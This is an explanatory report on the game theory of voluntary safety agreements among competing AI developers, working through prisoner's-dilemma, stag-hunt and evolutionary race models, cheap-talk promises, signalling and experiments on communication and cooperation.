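# Voluntary safety agreements among competing AI developers: how they form and whether they are kept

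## What a voluntary safety agreement is and why rivals struggle to keep one

A voluntary safety agreement is a set of promises that several companies choose to make together, committing them to precautions that take time or money. In artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The precautions range from testing a model for dangerous abilities before release to pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability development so that safety work can keep up. Any of these precautions may slow a developer down, and its rivals can use the delay to overtake it.

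People use the word "commitment" for several arrangements that bind companies in different ways. A pledge is a public promise by one company. In September 2026 Anthropic "unilaterally" promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to its offices and systems, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In an agreement among companies, the signatories owe something to one another. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, signed one in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Government officials can also bring companies together to sign a code, as six companies did with the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety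 commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Law binds a company whether or not it agreed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI.

The easiest agreements to keep are those that require companies to give up little. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its members have shared the information they agreed to share. A company that warns its rivals of a new way to break a model's safeguards gives up little and gets warnings back. Agreements to slow down are harder to keep. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for pacing, on the ground that no lab could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs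 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". It matters a good deal whether this common label is accurate.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND built a small model of a technology race that can produce this dilemma. Their players are countries, but the same arithmetic applies to two developers. Suppose the first to reach a breakthrough gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both hold back, or both race, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other still has a one-in-four chance of being first. If either races, both lose 1, because a catastrophe would hit them both.

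| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Developer 1's payoff comes first in each cell. A developer that races alone gets 7, which is three quarters of 10 plus one quarter of 2, minus the shared loss of 1. Racing brings a developer 7 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival races. So both race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back.

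A promise to hold back, with no penalty for breaking it, changes none of these numbers. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk. Suppose instead that each developer promises to hold back and loses 1.5 if it races anyway. Racing alone now yields 5.5 instead of 7, which is less than the 6 each developer gets when both hold back, so mutual restraint can hold. It is still fragile, because a developer that expects its rival to race gets 3.5 from racing too and only 3 from holding back. The penalty must exceed 2 for holding back to be the better choice whatever the rival does.

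With more than two developers, the same temptation takes the form of free riding, in which a developer benefits from others' precautions without taking its own. Suppose each of five developers can take a precaution that sets it back 3 units but spares all five a loss of 1 unit each. If all five take it, each gains 2. If one skips it, that developer gains 4 and the others gain only 1 each. Having more competitors may make the problem worse. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda, one of the researchers who modeled such competition, said in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The same researchers found that a company can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer course, if the commitment is credible.

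### The stag hunt

Now change one number. Let the shared loss from racing be 3 instead of 1, and leave everything else alone.

| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which restraint is the better choice if and only if the other side also shows restraint. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If its rival holds back, a developer now gets 6 by holding back and 5 by racing. If its rival races, it still does better by racing, which gets it 3 instead of 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone.

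In a stag hunt, each developer prefers to keep the agreement as long as its rival does too, so nobody needs to fine it for leaving. Each does need confidence in the other. With these payoffs, a developer must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better bet. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a treaty in a stag hunt does not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

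Public statements in favor of restraint provide only a little of that assurance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He may well mean it, but in both tables a developer that intends to race also gains if its rival holds back, so it too has a reason to call for restraint. A listener who knows this will want evidence that an insincere company would find hard to fake.

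### Which game the developers are in

In the RAND model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt when it is smaller. Here A is the first prize, B is the second, x is the chance that a developer holding back beats one that races, and c is the shared loss. With the numbers above, (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the first table, with a loss of 1, shows a prisoner's dilemma, and the second, with a loss of 3, shows a stag hunt.

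The LessWrong essay derives a similar threshold differently. It sets the payoff at zero if nobody builds a superintelligent system. A lone builder wins W if the system turns out to be controllable and suffers a catastrophe, D, if it does not. Building alone stops being attractive once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + |D|). That threshold is 10 per cent for someone who thinks the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent for someone who thinks the two are equal in size. A commenter objected that an individual decision-maker's prize might include a vastly longer life, which would raise the threshold. The author conceded that company heads, at least, might think that way.

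There is a further reason for doubt when the players are companies, because a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who own no part of any AI developer. The c in a company's table includes only the losses that the company itself expects to bear. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) deliberately took this narrow view in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment, and a disaster costs them only their future profits. Even so, these selfish firms sometimes pace. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern of the two. Either pattern can last at intermediate risk, and only pacing lasts at high risk. Firms that also counted everyone else's losses would pace more readily.

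So the "classic prisoner's dilemma" is one of several possibilities, and which one holds depends on quantities that nobody has measured and on whether the players agree about them. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides see the same risks and rewards. Without that assumption, a developer that puts the shared loss at 3 may face one that puts it at 1 and will race regardless, so the first has no reason to hold back either. Arms control has the same ambiguity. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the "security dilemma", in which one state's weapons make the others less safe and prompt them to arm, as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

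Rivals may also face no dilemma, because both prefer mutual racing. In this game, called Deadlock, an agreement offers them nothing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that resemble Deadlock in a single round, where two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. The dilemma appears over the whole race. Two safe players then expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so safety is the better joint outcome once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treated responsible development as a collective action problem between companies, provided that the companies would themselves prefer risks closer to what is best for society. They believed that many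 do. Companies without that preference would have little reason to make a voluntary agreement.

Repetition can help rivals keep an agreement when they don't know which round will be the last, because each can threaten to race in the next round if the other races in this one. If they do know, the threat fails, because both will race in the last round, hence also in the one before, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues add that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can stand in for human thought on most tasks of economic or military value, would arrive once and end the game. Using the numbers in the first table, and assuming each side fixes its course in advance, if each round has a 90 per cent chance of leaving the race undecided, restraint holds as long as it yields about 0.11 more per round than racing past a restrained rival would. At 50 per cent, it has to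 yield a full 1 more. An agreement that was easy to keep early on can therefore fail as the race nears its end.

### What happens when companies copy one another

The reasoning so far assumes that developers calculate which choice serves them best. A population game assumes only that many players meet repeatedly and copy behaviour that succeeds. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, applied this method to promises to act safely, with payoffs taken from a model of an AI race.

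Such a game starts from a table of payoffs like those above. Each player meets others and earns an average. Every so often a player, A, compares its earnings with those of another, B, and may copy B's behaviour. The usual formula for the probability is the Fermi rule:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

Here f_A and f_B are the two players' earnings, and β measures how strongly earnings sway the decision. With β = 1, a developer earning 5 copies one earning 7 with a probability of about 0.88. With β = 0.1, that probability falls to 0.55, close to even odds. Players also sometimes copy someone who earns less, by mistake.

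If players only imitated each other, they would all end up behaving alike and never change again, so modellers let a player occasionally switch at random. When these switches are rare, the whole population behaves alike nearly all the time, but occasionally one player's new behaviour spreads to everyone. Modellers report the long-run share of time the population spends in each behaviour. For example, if a lone racer converts a restrained population 3 times in 100, and a lone restrained developer converts a racing population once in 100, the population races three quarters of the time.

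In a large population a simple test shows which way the traffic runs. Behaviour A is risk-dominant over B, meaning that it does better on average when the rival is equally likely to choose either one, if

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B)

where π(A,B) is what an A-player earns against a B-player. In the stag hunt above, holding back scores 6 + 1 = 7 and racing 5 + 3 = 8, so racing is risk-dominant even though mutual restraint is the best outcome for everyone.

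A stag hunt therefore does not reliably produce restraint on its own. With a hundred developers and β = 1, those payoffs lead the population to race almost all the time in the long run. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only when the shared loss exceeds 4, twice the level at which the game becomes a stag hunt. Between 2 and 4, developers that trust one another can be right to hold back, but imitation and accident tend to return them to racing eventually.

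How far this applies to the real industry is debatable. Han and colleagues used populations of 100, while the Frontier Model Forum had six member firms in June 2026, according to its director's congressional testimony (Meserole 2026). Executives also plan ahead and negotiate as well as copy each other. And the model's long-run results can take a very long time to emerge, so a few companies that start out restrained might stay that way for as long as anyone cares about. The long-run shares are best read as showing the direction of the pressure on companies.

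### Bottom-up, top-down and the order of the questions

In the scheme that Han and colleagues call "bottom-up", developers that want to act safely bind themselves to one another, and those that stay out face no penalty. More generally, companies form a bottom-up agreement themselves, often starting with just a few of them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes one example, a standards body that three developers plan to set up without government oversight. A top-down rule comes from a central authority and applies to every company. Many real cases fall in between, including the White House accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the accord's signatories are "going to be policing each other".

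Whoever designs an agreement has to settle a series of questions in order, because a wrong answer to an early question wastes the work that follows. Someone judging an existing agreement can ask the same questions in the same order.

1. Does the race need an agreement at all, or would developers act safely, or be right to take risks, without one?
2. How can one rival open talks without merely handing the others an advantage?
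3. What may competitors lawfully discuss and agree?
4. Should the companies write the rules, or a government?
5. How many developers must join, and which ones, before restraint is worth its cost to those inside?
6. What does a company lose if it breaks its word, and who makes it pay?
7. Which members have the strongest reasons to leave, and when?
8. How would the others find out?
9. How well have companies kept comparable promises in the past?

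## Working out whether the race needs an agreement

An agreement to develop safely is worth negotiating only if developers would otherwise take risks that they would all prefer to avoid. If the danger is small, they may all do better by hurrying, and if it is large enough, each may be careful for its own sake. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of an AI race that separates these cases. Han and colleagues' 2021 paper on voluntary commitments uses a simpler version, which has six parameters and needs only arithmetic.

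### The model

In one model of the race, two developers compete to dominate a field of AI, which takes W steps. In each round, a developer chooses either safe development, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or unsafe development, which adds no cost and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. While the race lasts, the two share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize, B, and the two split it if they finish together.

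A developer that skips precautions in every round has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability is half that for a developer that skips them half the time, and zero for one that never skips them.

In a single round, before any disaster, a developer earns:

| | Rival develops safely | Rival develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Develops safely** | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
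| **Develops unsafely** | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

In their main example, Han and colleagues set b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. In a single round, a safe developer then earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, so unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does.

In the model of the whole race, each developer either always acts safely or never does, and its payoff is its average earnings per round over the rounds it takes to finish. A safe developer needs W rounds and an unsafe one needs only W/s, so the whole prize, B, is worth B/W per round to a safe winner and sB/W per round to an unsafe one.

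| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2) |

The prize is missing from the top right cell because a safe developer always loses to an unsafe one. The safe developer does not get the prize even if the winner then suffers a disaster.

### Three zones

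In a short race, the prize is much larger than the other terms in the payoffs. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, it is worth 100 per round, while the whole market is worth 4. If we drop the small terms and divide by B/W, a safe developer's payoff is 1/2 against another safe developer and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer's payoff is (1 − p_r)s against a safe developer and (1 − p_r)s/2 against another unsafe one.

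Two boundaries follow. Developers are jointly better off safe when 1/2 exceeds (1 − p_r)s/2, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Safe development is risk-dominant, so that imitation favours it in a large population, when 1/2 + 0 exceeds (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the boundaries are 0.333 and 0.778. Han and colleagues call the range below 0.333 the innovation zone, where developers act unsafely and earn more that way. In the compliance zone, above 0.778, they act safely and are better off for it. In the dilemma zone, between the two boundaries, all would gain from safe development, but competition selects unsafe development. Developers need an agreement to get what they jointly prefer only in the dilemma zone.

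The dilemma zone is wide because an unsafe developer competing against a safe one takes the whole prize. The risk of losing everything has to be high before it outweighs that temptation.

### Where trust might be enough

The dilemma zone contains two different games. Here are the payoffs at two levels of risk inside it, using the full matrix:

| Developer's choice and its rival's | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.75 |
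|---|---|---|
| Safe, rival safe | 51 | 51 |
| Safe, rival unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, rival safe | 60.96 | 38.1 |
| Unsafe, rival unsafe | 30.8 | 19.25 |

At 0.6, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Acting unsafely raises a developer's payoff by about 10 if its rival is safe and by about 30 if its rival is unsafe, so both act unsafely and get 30.8 each instead of the 51 they would get if both were safe. At 0.75, the race becomes a stag hunt. Acting unsafely against a safe rival now lowers a developer's payoff by 12.9, so a developer prefers to stay safe as long as its rival does.

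Imitation still leads to unsafe development at 0.75, because unsafe play scores 38.1 + 19.25 = 57.35 in the risk-dominance test and safe play scores 51.6.

The game changes at the level of risk where an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns exactly 51, which is when 152.4(1 − p_r) = 51, or p_r = 0.665. Ignoring the small terms again, the formula is 1 − 1/(2s), which gives 0.667. This boundary is calculated from the published matrix; Han and colleagues report only the two outer boundaries. It separates the risks at which an agreement needs a penalty from those at which assurance might be enough.

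| Risk of disaster (s = 1.5) | Game | Imitation favours | What an agreement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.33 | Deadlock | Unsafe | The racers themselves want none |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe | A penalty for breaking it |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Stag hunt | Unsafe | Strong assurance, or a penalty |
| Above about 0.78 | Stag hunt | Safe | Modest assurance |

The assurance a developer needs falls sharply as the risk rises. At a risk of 0.70, just past the point where the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, a developer must be about 81 per cent sure that its rival will act safely before it is worth doing the same. At 0.75 it must be 59 per cent sure, and at 0.9 only 17 per cent. A designer who thinks the race is just inside the stag hunt should probably still want a penalty, because a small error in the estimate could mean that the race is actually a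 prisoner's dilemma.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same sequence of games from different payoffs, including a Deadlock at low risk for some values of winning and losing. The order of the games therefore seems more reliable than the particular numbers.

More rivals make matters worse, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. With N developers, the lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. With five developers and s = 1.5, the upper boundary is 0.94, and the game changes at 1 − 1/(Ns), or 0.87, by the same reasoning as before.

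In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played a version of this race in groups of three to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because models that could recall the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking the race and calculating payoffs.

### Why the model favours unsafe development at low risk

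At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each, while two safe ones earn 51 each. Han and colleagues conclude that forcing safety on such a race would destroy value, and they say social welfare is highest in the innovation zone. This strong claim depends on how the model treats time and whom it counts.

If no disaster occurs, each developer in an unsafe pair earns 77 per round, 26 more than each developer in a safe pair. Only 1 of those 26 comes from saving the cost of precautions. The other 25 come from speed. Both pairs split the same prize, but the unsafe pair finishes in two thirds as many rounds, so each developer's share is larger per round.

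If one counts total earnings over the race instead, two safe developers get 5,100 each, and two unsafe ones get about 5,133 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The innovation zone then almost vanishes, because safety is better for the racers once the risk exceeds about 0.65 per cent. The laboratory version of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* falls in between, with a threshold of about 13 per cent. In that version, participants keep their total earnings, chance decides when the race ends, and unsafe play does not make it end sooner.

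Averaging per round makes sense for a company that starts another race as soon as it finishes one, or whose investors badly want their money early. It makes much less sense for a race that happens once. If artificial general intelligence would end the game, as Abraham and colleagues suppose, the company may have no next race in which to use the time it saved.

Then there is the question of whose welfare the model includes. "Social welfare" in *To regulate or not* is the average payoff of the developers. A disaster costs an unsafe developer its earnings and costs the public nothing. Suppose instead that each disaster also costs outsiders an amount h, in the same per-round units. Two unsafe developers are then worth 77(1 − p_r) − h × p_r each to society, and safety is better when

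p_r > 26/(77 + h)

When h is zero, this gives a threshold of 0.338, close to the published boundary. The threshold halves to 0.169 if outsiders lose as much as a successful unsafe developer earns, and falls to 0.031 if they lose ten times as much.

According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. If 10 per cent were the p_r of this model, with s = 1.5, the race would lie well inside the innovation zone, where everyone should hurry. Yet at that risk, safety would be the better choice if outsiders stood to lose more than about 2.4 times what a successful unsafe developer earns, and they would lose far more than that in an AI takeover.

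The model also leaves out the public's benefit from getting useful AI sooner, which would shift its conclusion in the opposite direction. The published conclusion may be about right if a failed product embarrasses its maker and harms nobody else. But if a disaster kills people, it is hard to see how earlier access could make up for the harm the model omits, unless the risk is very small.

Han and colleagues tested what they call collective risk, and their boundaries for short races still held. But in that test a disaster spreads only to the other developer in the race, which loses up to all of its own earnings. A safe developer racing an unsafe one earns 0.6, so it has almost nothing to lose. The test also did not change the payoffs when both developers are unsafe. If a disaster at either one wiped out the earnings of both, and the two risks were independent, the pair would do better by both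 being safe once each developer's risk exceeded about 0.19, instead of 0.34.

The model predicts that developers in the compliance zone will act safely without an agreement, because doing so protects them from disaster. That prediction could also fail if the disaster would harm every developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that strikes all players alike, and finds that raising its probability does not stop the race. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead anyway gains no protection by holding back, because it faces the same loss whichever of them moves first. High risk alone therefore does not make an agreement unnecessary for catastrophes of this kind.

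### What changes in a longer race

Everyday revenue matters more when the prize is far off. If the same prize takes a million steps to reach, it is worth only 0.01 per round, so the payoffs in the single-round table determine the outcome. Two safe developers then earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p_r) each. The pair therefore does better by being safe when the risk, p_r, is above 0.5, however fast unsafe development is.

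The longer race also gives developers time to respond to each other. *To regulate or not* includes a conditionally safe developer, which starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Including this strategy doesn't change the boundaries in a short race. In a long race, an unsafe developer can exploit a conditionally safe rival for only one round before that rival becomes unsafe too, and conditional safety is risk-dominant over unsafe development once the risk exceeds 0.25.

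Between 0.25 and 0.5, then, the dilemma is reversed, and developers tend to act safely although they would earn more if all took risks. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in that range, but there is reason to be wary of this advice. In their matrix, a conditional developer that copies an unsafe rival for almost the entire race runs no risk of disaster. When they let the rival's disaster wipe out the conditional developer's earnings too, its threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the reversed dilemma disappears. Their model also leaves out effects on outsiders, so the advice does not reflect them.

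In the original model, monitoring makes a difference in a long race but not in a short one. Others may discover unsafe development in any round, and the developer then earns nothing for that round. In a long race, the risk boundary above which safety is jointly better falls from 0.5 to 0.33 when the chance of discovery rises from zero to one half. In a short race, neither boundary changes, because an exposed developer loses some sales but can still win the prize. Losing its sales in later rounds too makes no difference. Exposure would have to threaten the prize to deter a developer that thinks it is near the finish.

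Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. But developers may not know which kind of race they are in, and their beliefs about it can matter as much as the truth. *To Regulate or Not*, the journal version of the original paper, cites the Thomas theorem, the idea that a belief can become real through its consequences. A company convinced that the finish is near will act as if it were in a short race, and its rivals will have to deal with that even if the finish is decades away.

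### Judging the risk in advance

All this assumes that someone can estimate p_r, which is difficult. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people cannot predict a technology's effects until they use it widely, and that by then it is hard to control. Han and colleagues call this a double bind. Estimating p_r is even harder in short races because they leave the least time to learn.

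The gain in speed from skipping precautions is uncertain too, and it moves every boundary:

| Speed of unsafe development (s) | Jointly better safe above | Stag hunt above | Imitation favours safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

At a risk of 0.4, a race is in the dilemma zone if skipping precautions makes a developer 50 per cent faster, and in the innovation zone if it doubles the developer's speed. Two companies could therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether they need an agreement, because precautions slow one of them more than the other. The table also suggests making safety tests cheaper and faster, which would bring s closer to 1 and shrink the range of risks over which developers can claim that skipping precautions benefits them all.

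Developers act unsafely in both the innovation zone and the dilemma zone, so their behavior doesn't show which zone they are in, and the fact that everyone is racing is not evidence that racing is beneficial. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found a starker case in their model, where firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value.

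Knowing that the risk is high may not make people careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, Domingos and Han analysed 338 participants playing a two-player race with the same single-round payoffs. A player who took every possible risk and won or tied faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything. The researchers had predicted more safe choices at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference.

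The rival's previous choice mattered more. Among players who were level in the race and had just acted safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just acted unsafely. This pattern came from exploratory analysis. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when a disaster would hurt others. Still, it is evidence against relying on high risk to keep a race safe without an agreement.

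A developer that doesn't know the risk can still decide which joint outcome it prefers using only its average estimate, because payoffs in the model fall in a straight line as p_r rises. Suppose it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. At the average of 0.4, two unsafe developers can expect 46.2 each, and two safe ones get 51 each. The developer should want an agreement now, even though there is an even chance that the agreement will prove unnecessary. Counting outsiders' losses as well lowers the average risk needed to justify an agreement.

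Punishing all unsafe development requires knowing which zone the race is in, because in the innovation zone the punishment leaves developers worse off. Han and colleagues therefore prefer an opt-in penalty, which falls only on developers that promised to act safely. Developers can also revise their choice as evidence arrives, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which continuously adjust their speed. But before rivals can agree on any of this, they must compare their estimates of the danger and of the delay that precautions cause, and each may hesitate to reveal how much it would lose by pausing.

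## Opening talks between rivals

Talks can change what a developer believes about its rival, and therefore how it acts, even though they do not change the payoffs in a race. In a stag hunt, talks can also settle which of the two stable outcomes both sides expect. Rivals that keep meeting can agree on rules for interpreting each other's conduct, so that neither mistakes a large chip order, for example, for the start of a sprint.

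### When to believe a promise that costs nothing

A statement of intent deserves belief if it passes two tests that the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin used in *Cheap Talk* (1996). The first is whether it is self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to keep to it once the listener believed it. The second is whether it is self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

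In the prisoner's dilemma with a shared loss of 1, a promise to hold back fails both tests. If the rival believes the promise, the developer gets 7 by racing and 6 by keeping its word. In the stag hunt, with a shared loss of 3, the promise passes the first test, because a developer whose rival believes the promise gets 6 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. The promise still fails the second test, because a developer that means to race also gains if its rival holds back.

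Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each player would promise to cooperate even if they planned to defect, so Aumann concluded that the listener learns nothing from the promise.

Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway. Much depends on when the speaker decides. A promise from a company that has already decided to race is worthless, as Aumann says, but a company that is undecided and would prefer mutual restraint has a reason to hold back if its rival believes it. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness tested whether this timing matters. Players cooperated much more often when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action than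 when the sender chose first.

A promise can also carry information if some insincere speakers are unwilling to lie. In the stag hunt, a developer must be more than two-thirds sure of its rival before holding back is the better choice. Suppose it starts out 50 per cent sure, and a sincere rival would always promise restraint. Hearing the promise leaves the estimate unchanged if an insincere rival would always make it too, but raises it to 71 per cent, which is just enough, if an insincere rival would make it only 40 per cent of the time. Talk can therefore make restraint the better choice without making the developer certain, provided that it was already close to trusting its rival.

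### How a signal spreads, and how mimics wear it out

Signals can matter even among players who don't calculate and only copy what succeeds. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), gave players signals that carried no penalty and initially had no meaning. He found that evolving populations became more likely to settle on hunting stag. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms extended the idea to finite populations in *Co-evolution of Pre-play Signaling and Cooperation* (2011). Each of their strategies consists of a signal to send and a response to every signal a player might receive. Two signals give 8 possible strategies, three give 24 and four give 64.

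The process is easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma, where two racing developers get 5 each:

1. Everyone races and sends signal A.
2. One developer starts sending signal B, which nobody has used. It holds back with others that send B and races against those that send A. It loses nothing by this, because it still gets 5 against every racer.
3. A second developer happens to copy it. When the two meet, they recognise each other, hold back and get 6 each. They now earn more than the rest, so others copy them, and restraint spreads.
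4. A mimic appears, which sends B and races anyway. It gets 7 from each developer that trusts the signal and leaves it with 3. The mimic's behaviour spreads in turn, until everyone sends B and everyone races.
5. Nobody uses A any more, so the next pair of cooperators can find each other with it.

Santos and colleagues found that cooperation became more common as the number of available signals grew. With more signals, cooperators have more ways to find one another after defectors start copying the signal they had been using.

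The figures below show how much difference this makes for the two payoff tables from the start. They give the long-run share of time that the population spends in restraint. They come from a simplified version of the process in which developers imitate by the Fermi rule with β = 1, an unused signal is always available, and the only rare switches are to a new signal or to mimicry, each equally common.

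| | 6 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no signals | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, fresh signal available | About 25% | About 10% |
| Stag hunt, no signals | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Stag hunt, fresh signal available | 50% | Nearly 100% |

In the large stag hunt, signals reverse the result. A mimic gets only 5 from its trusting neighbours, while they get 6 from one another, so hardly anyone copies it. In a group of six, the mimic does better because its racing lowers the average payoff of its five competitors. Signals produce some periods of restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, but it never becomes safe.

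Real companies have memories and reputations, and they don't choose words at random. Still, the model explains why a phrase such as "we support pacing" loses its value as it becomes popular. Once every chief executive uses it, it no longer distinguishes one developer from another, and a developer that wants to be recognised has to do something the others have not done.

Ideally, an opening gesture should require a larger sacrifice than an insincere company is willing to make. Suppose one developer puts the shared loss at 3 and would keep an agreement, while another puts it at 1 and would cheat. If its rival trusts it, the first gains 3 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint. The second gains only 2, moving from 5 to 7, by racing while its rival holds back. A gesture that requires a sacrifice of 2.5 from either developer is therefore worthwhile only for the first. The range between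 2 and 3 is narrow, and a company may not know where it lies. The sacrifice must also be measured after subtracting the value of any publicity, recruits or investors that the gesture attracts.

### What happens when people talk

Experiments on talk give more reason for hope than the theory does. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had pairs play a stag hunt in which the cautious choice always paid the same. Without messages, players almost never reached the better outcome. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce an intention, and about 90 per cent of the time when both could. But a cautious player in that game gained nothing by misleading the other, so Aumann's objection had little force.

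Ostrom, Walker and Gardner studied a harder case in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Eight people each decided how many of their tokens to put into a shared resource, such as a fishery, and how many into a private investment with a fixed return. The group earned most from the resource if its members put in a total of 36 tokens. Players who cared only about their own earnings would put in a total of 64 and get 39 per cent of the possible gain.

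Groups with 25 tokens per person did even worse when they could not talk, getting 21 per cent. A single face-to-face discussion raised the figure to 55 per cent, and a discussion before every round raised it to 73 per cent. The rate of defection from agreements was 25 per cent after one discussion and 13 per cent with repeated discussions. The players learned only the group's total, so they could see that somebody had cheated but not who. They could only complain at the next meeting, which seems to have had some effect.

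Two meta-analyses have found much the same. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) combined experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that discussion raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points in one-shot games and by about 40 in repeated ones. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) covered 45 effect sizes and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. It was also stronger in larger groups.

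These participants were mostly deciding for themselves, with small sums at stake. A chief executive answers to investors, may not control what a research team does next month, and could leave the job before the promise falls due. Public exchanges between the heads of AI companies are also more like written messages than a long conversation. Balliet's lower figure is probably the better guide to an exchange of posts, though even it may be too high.

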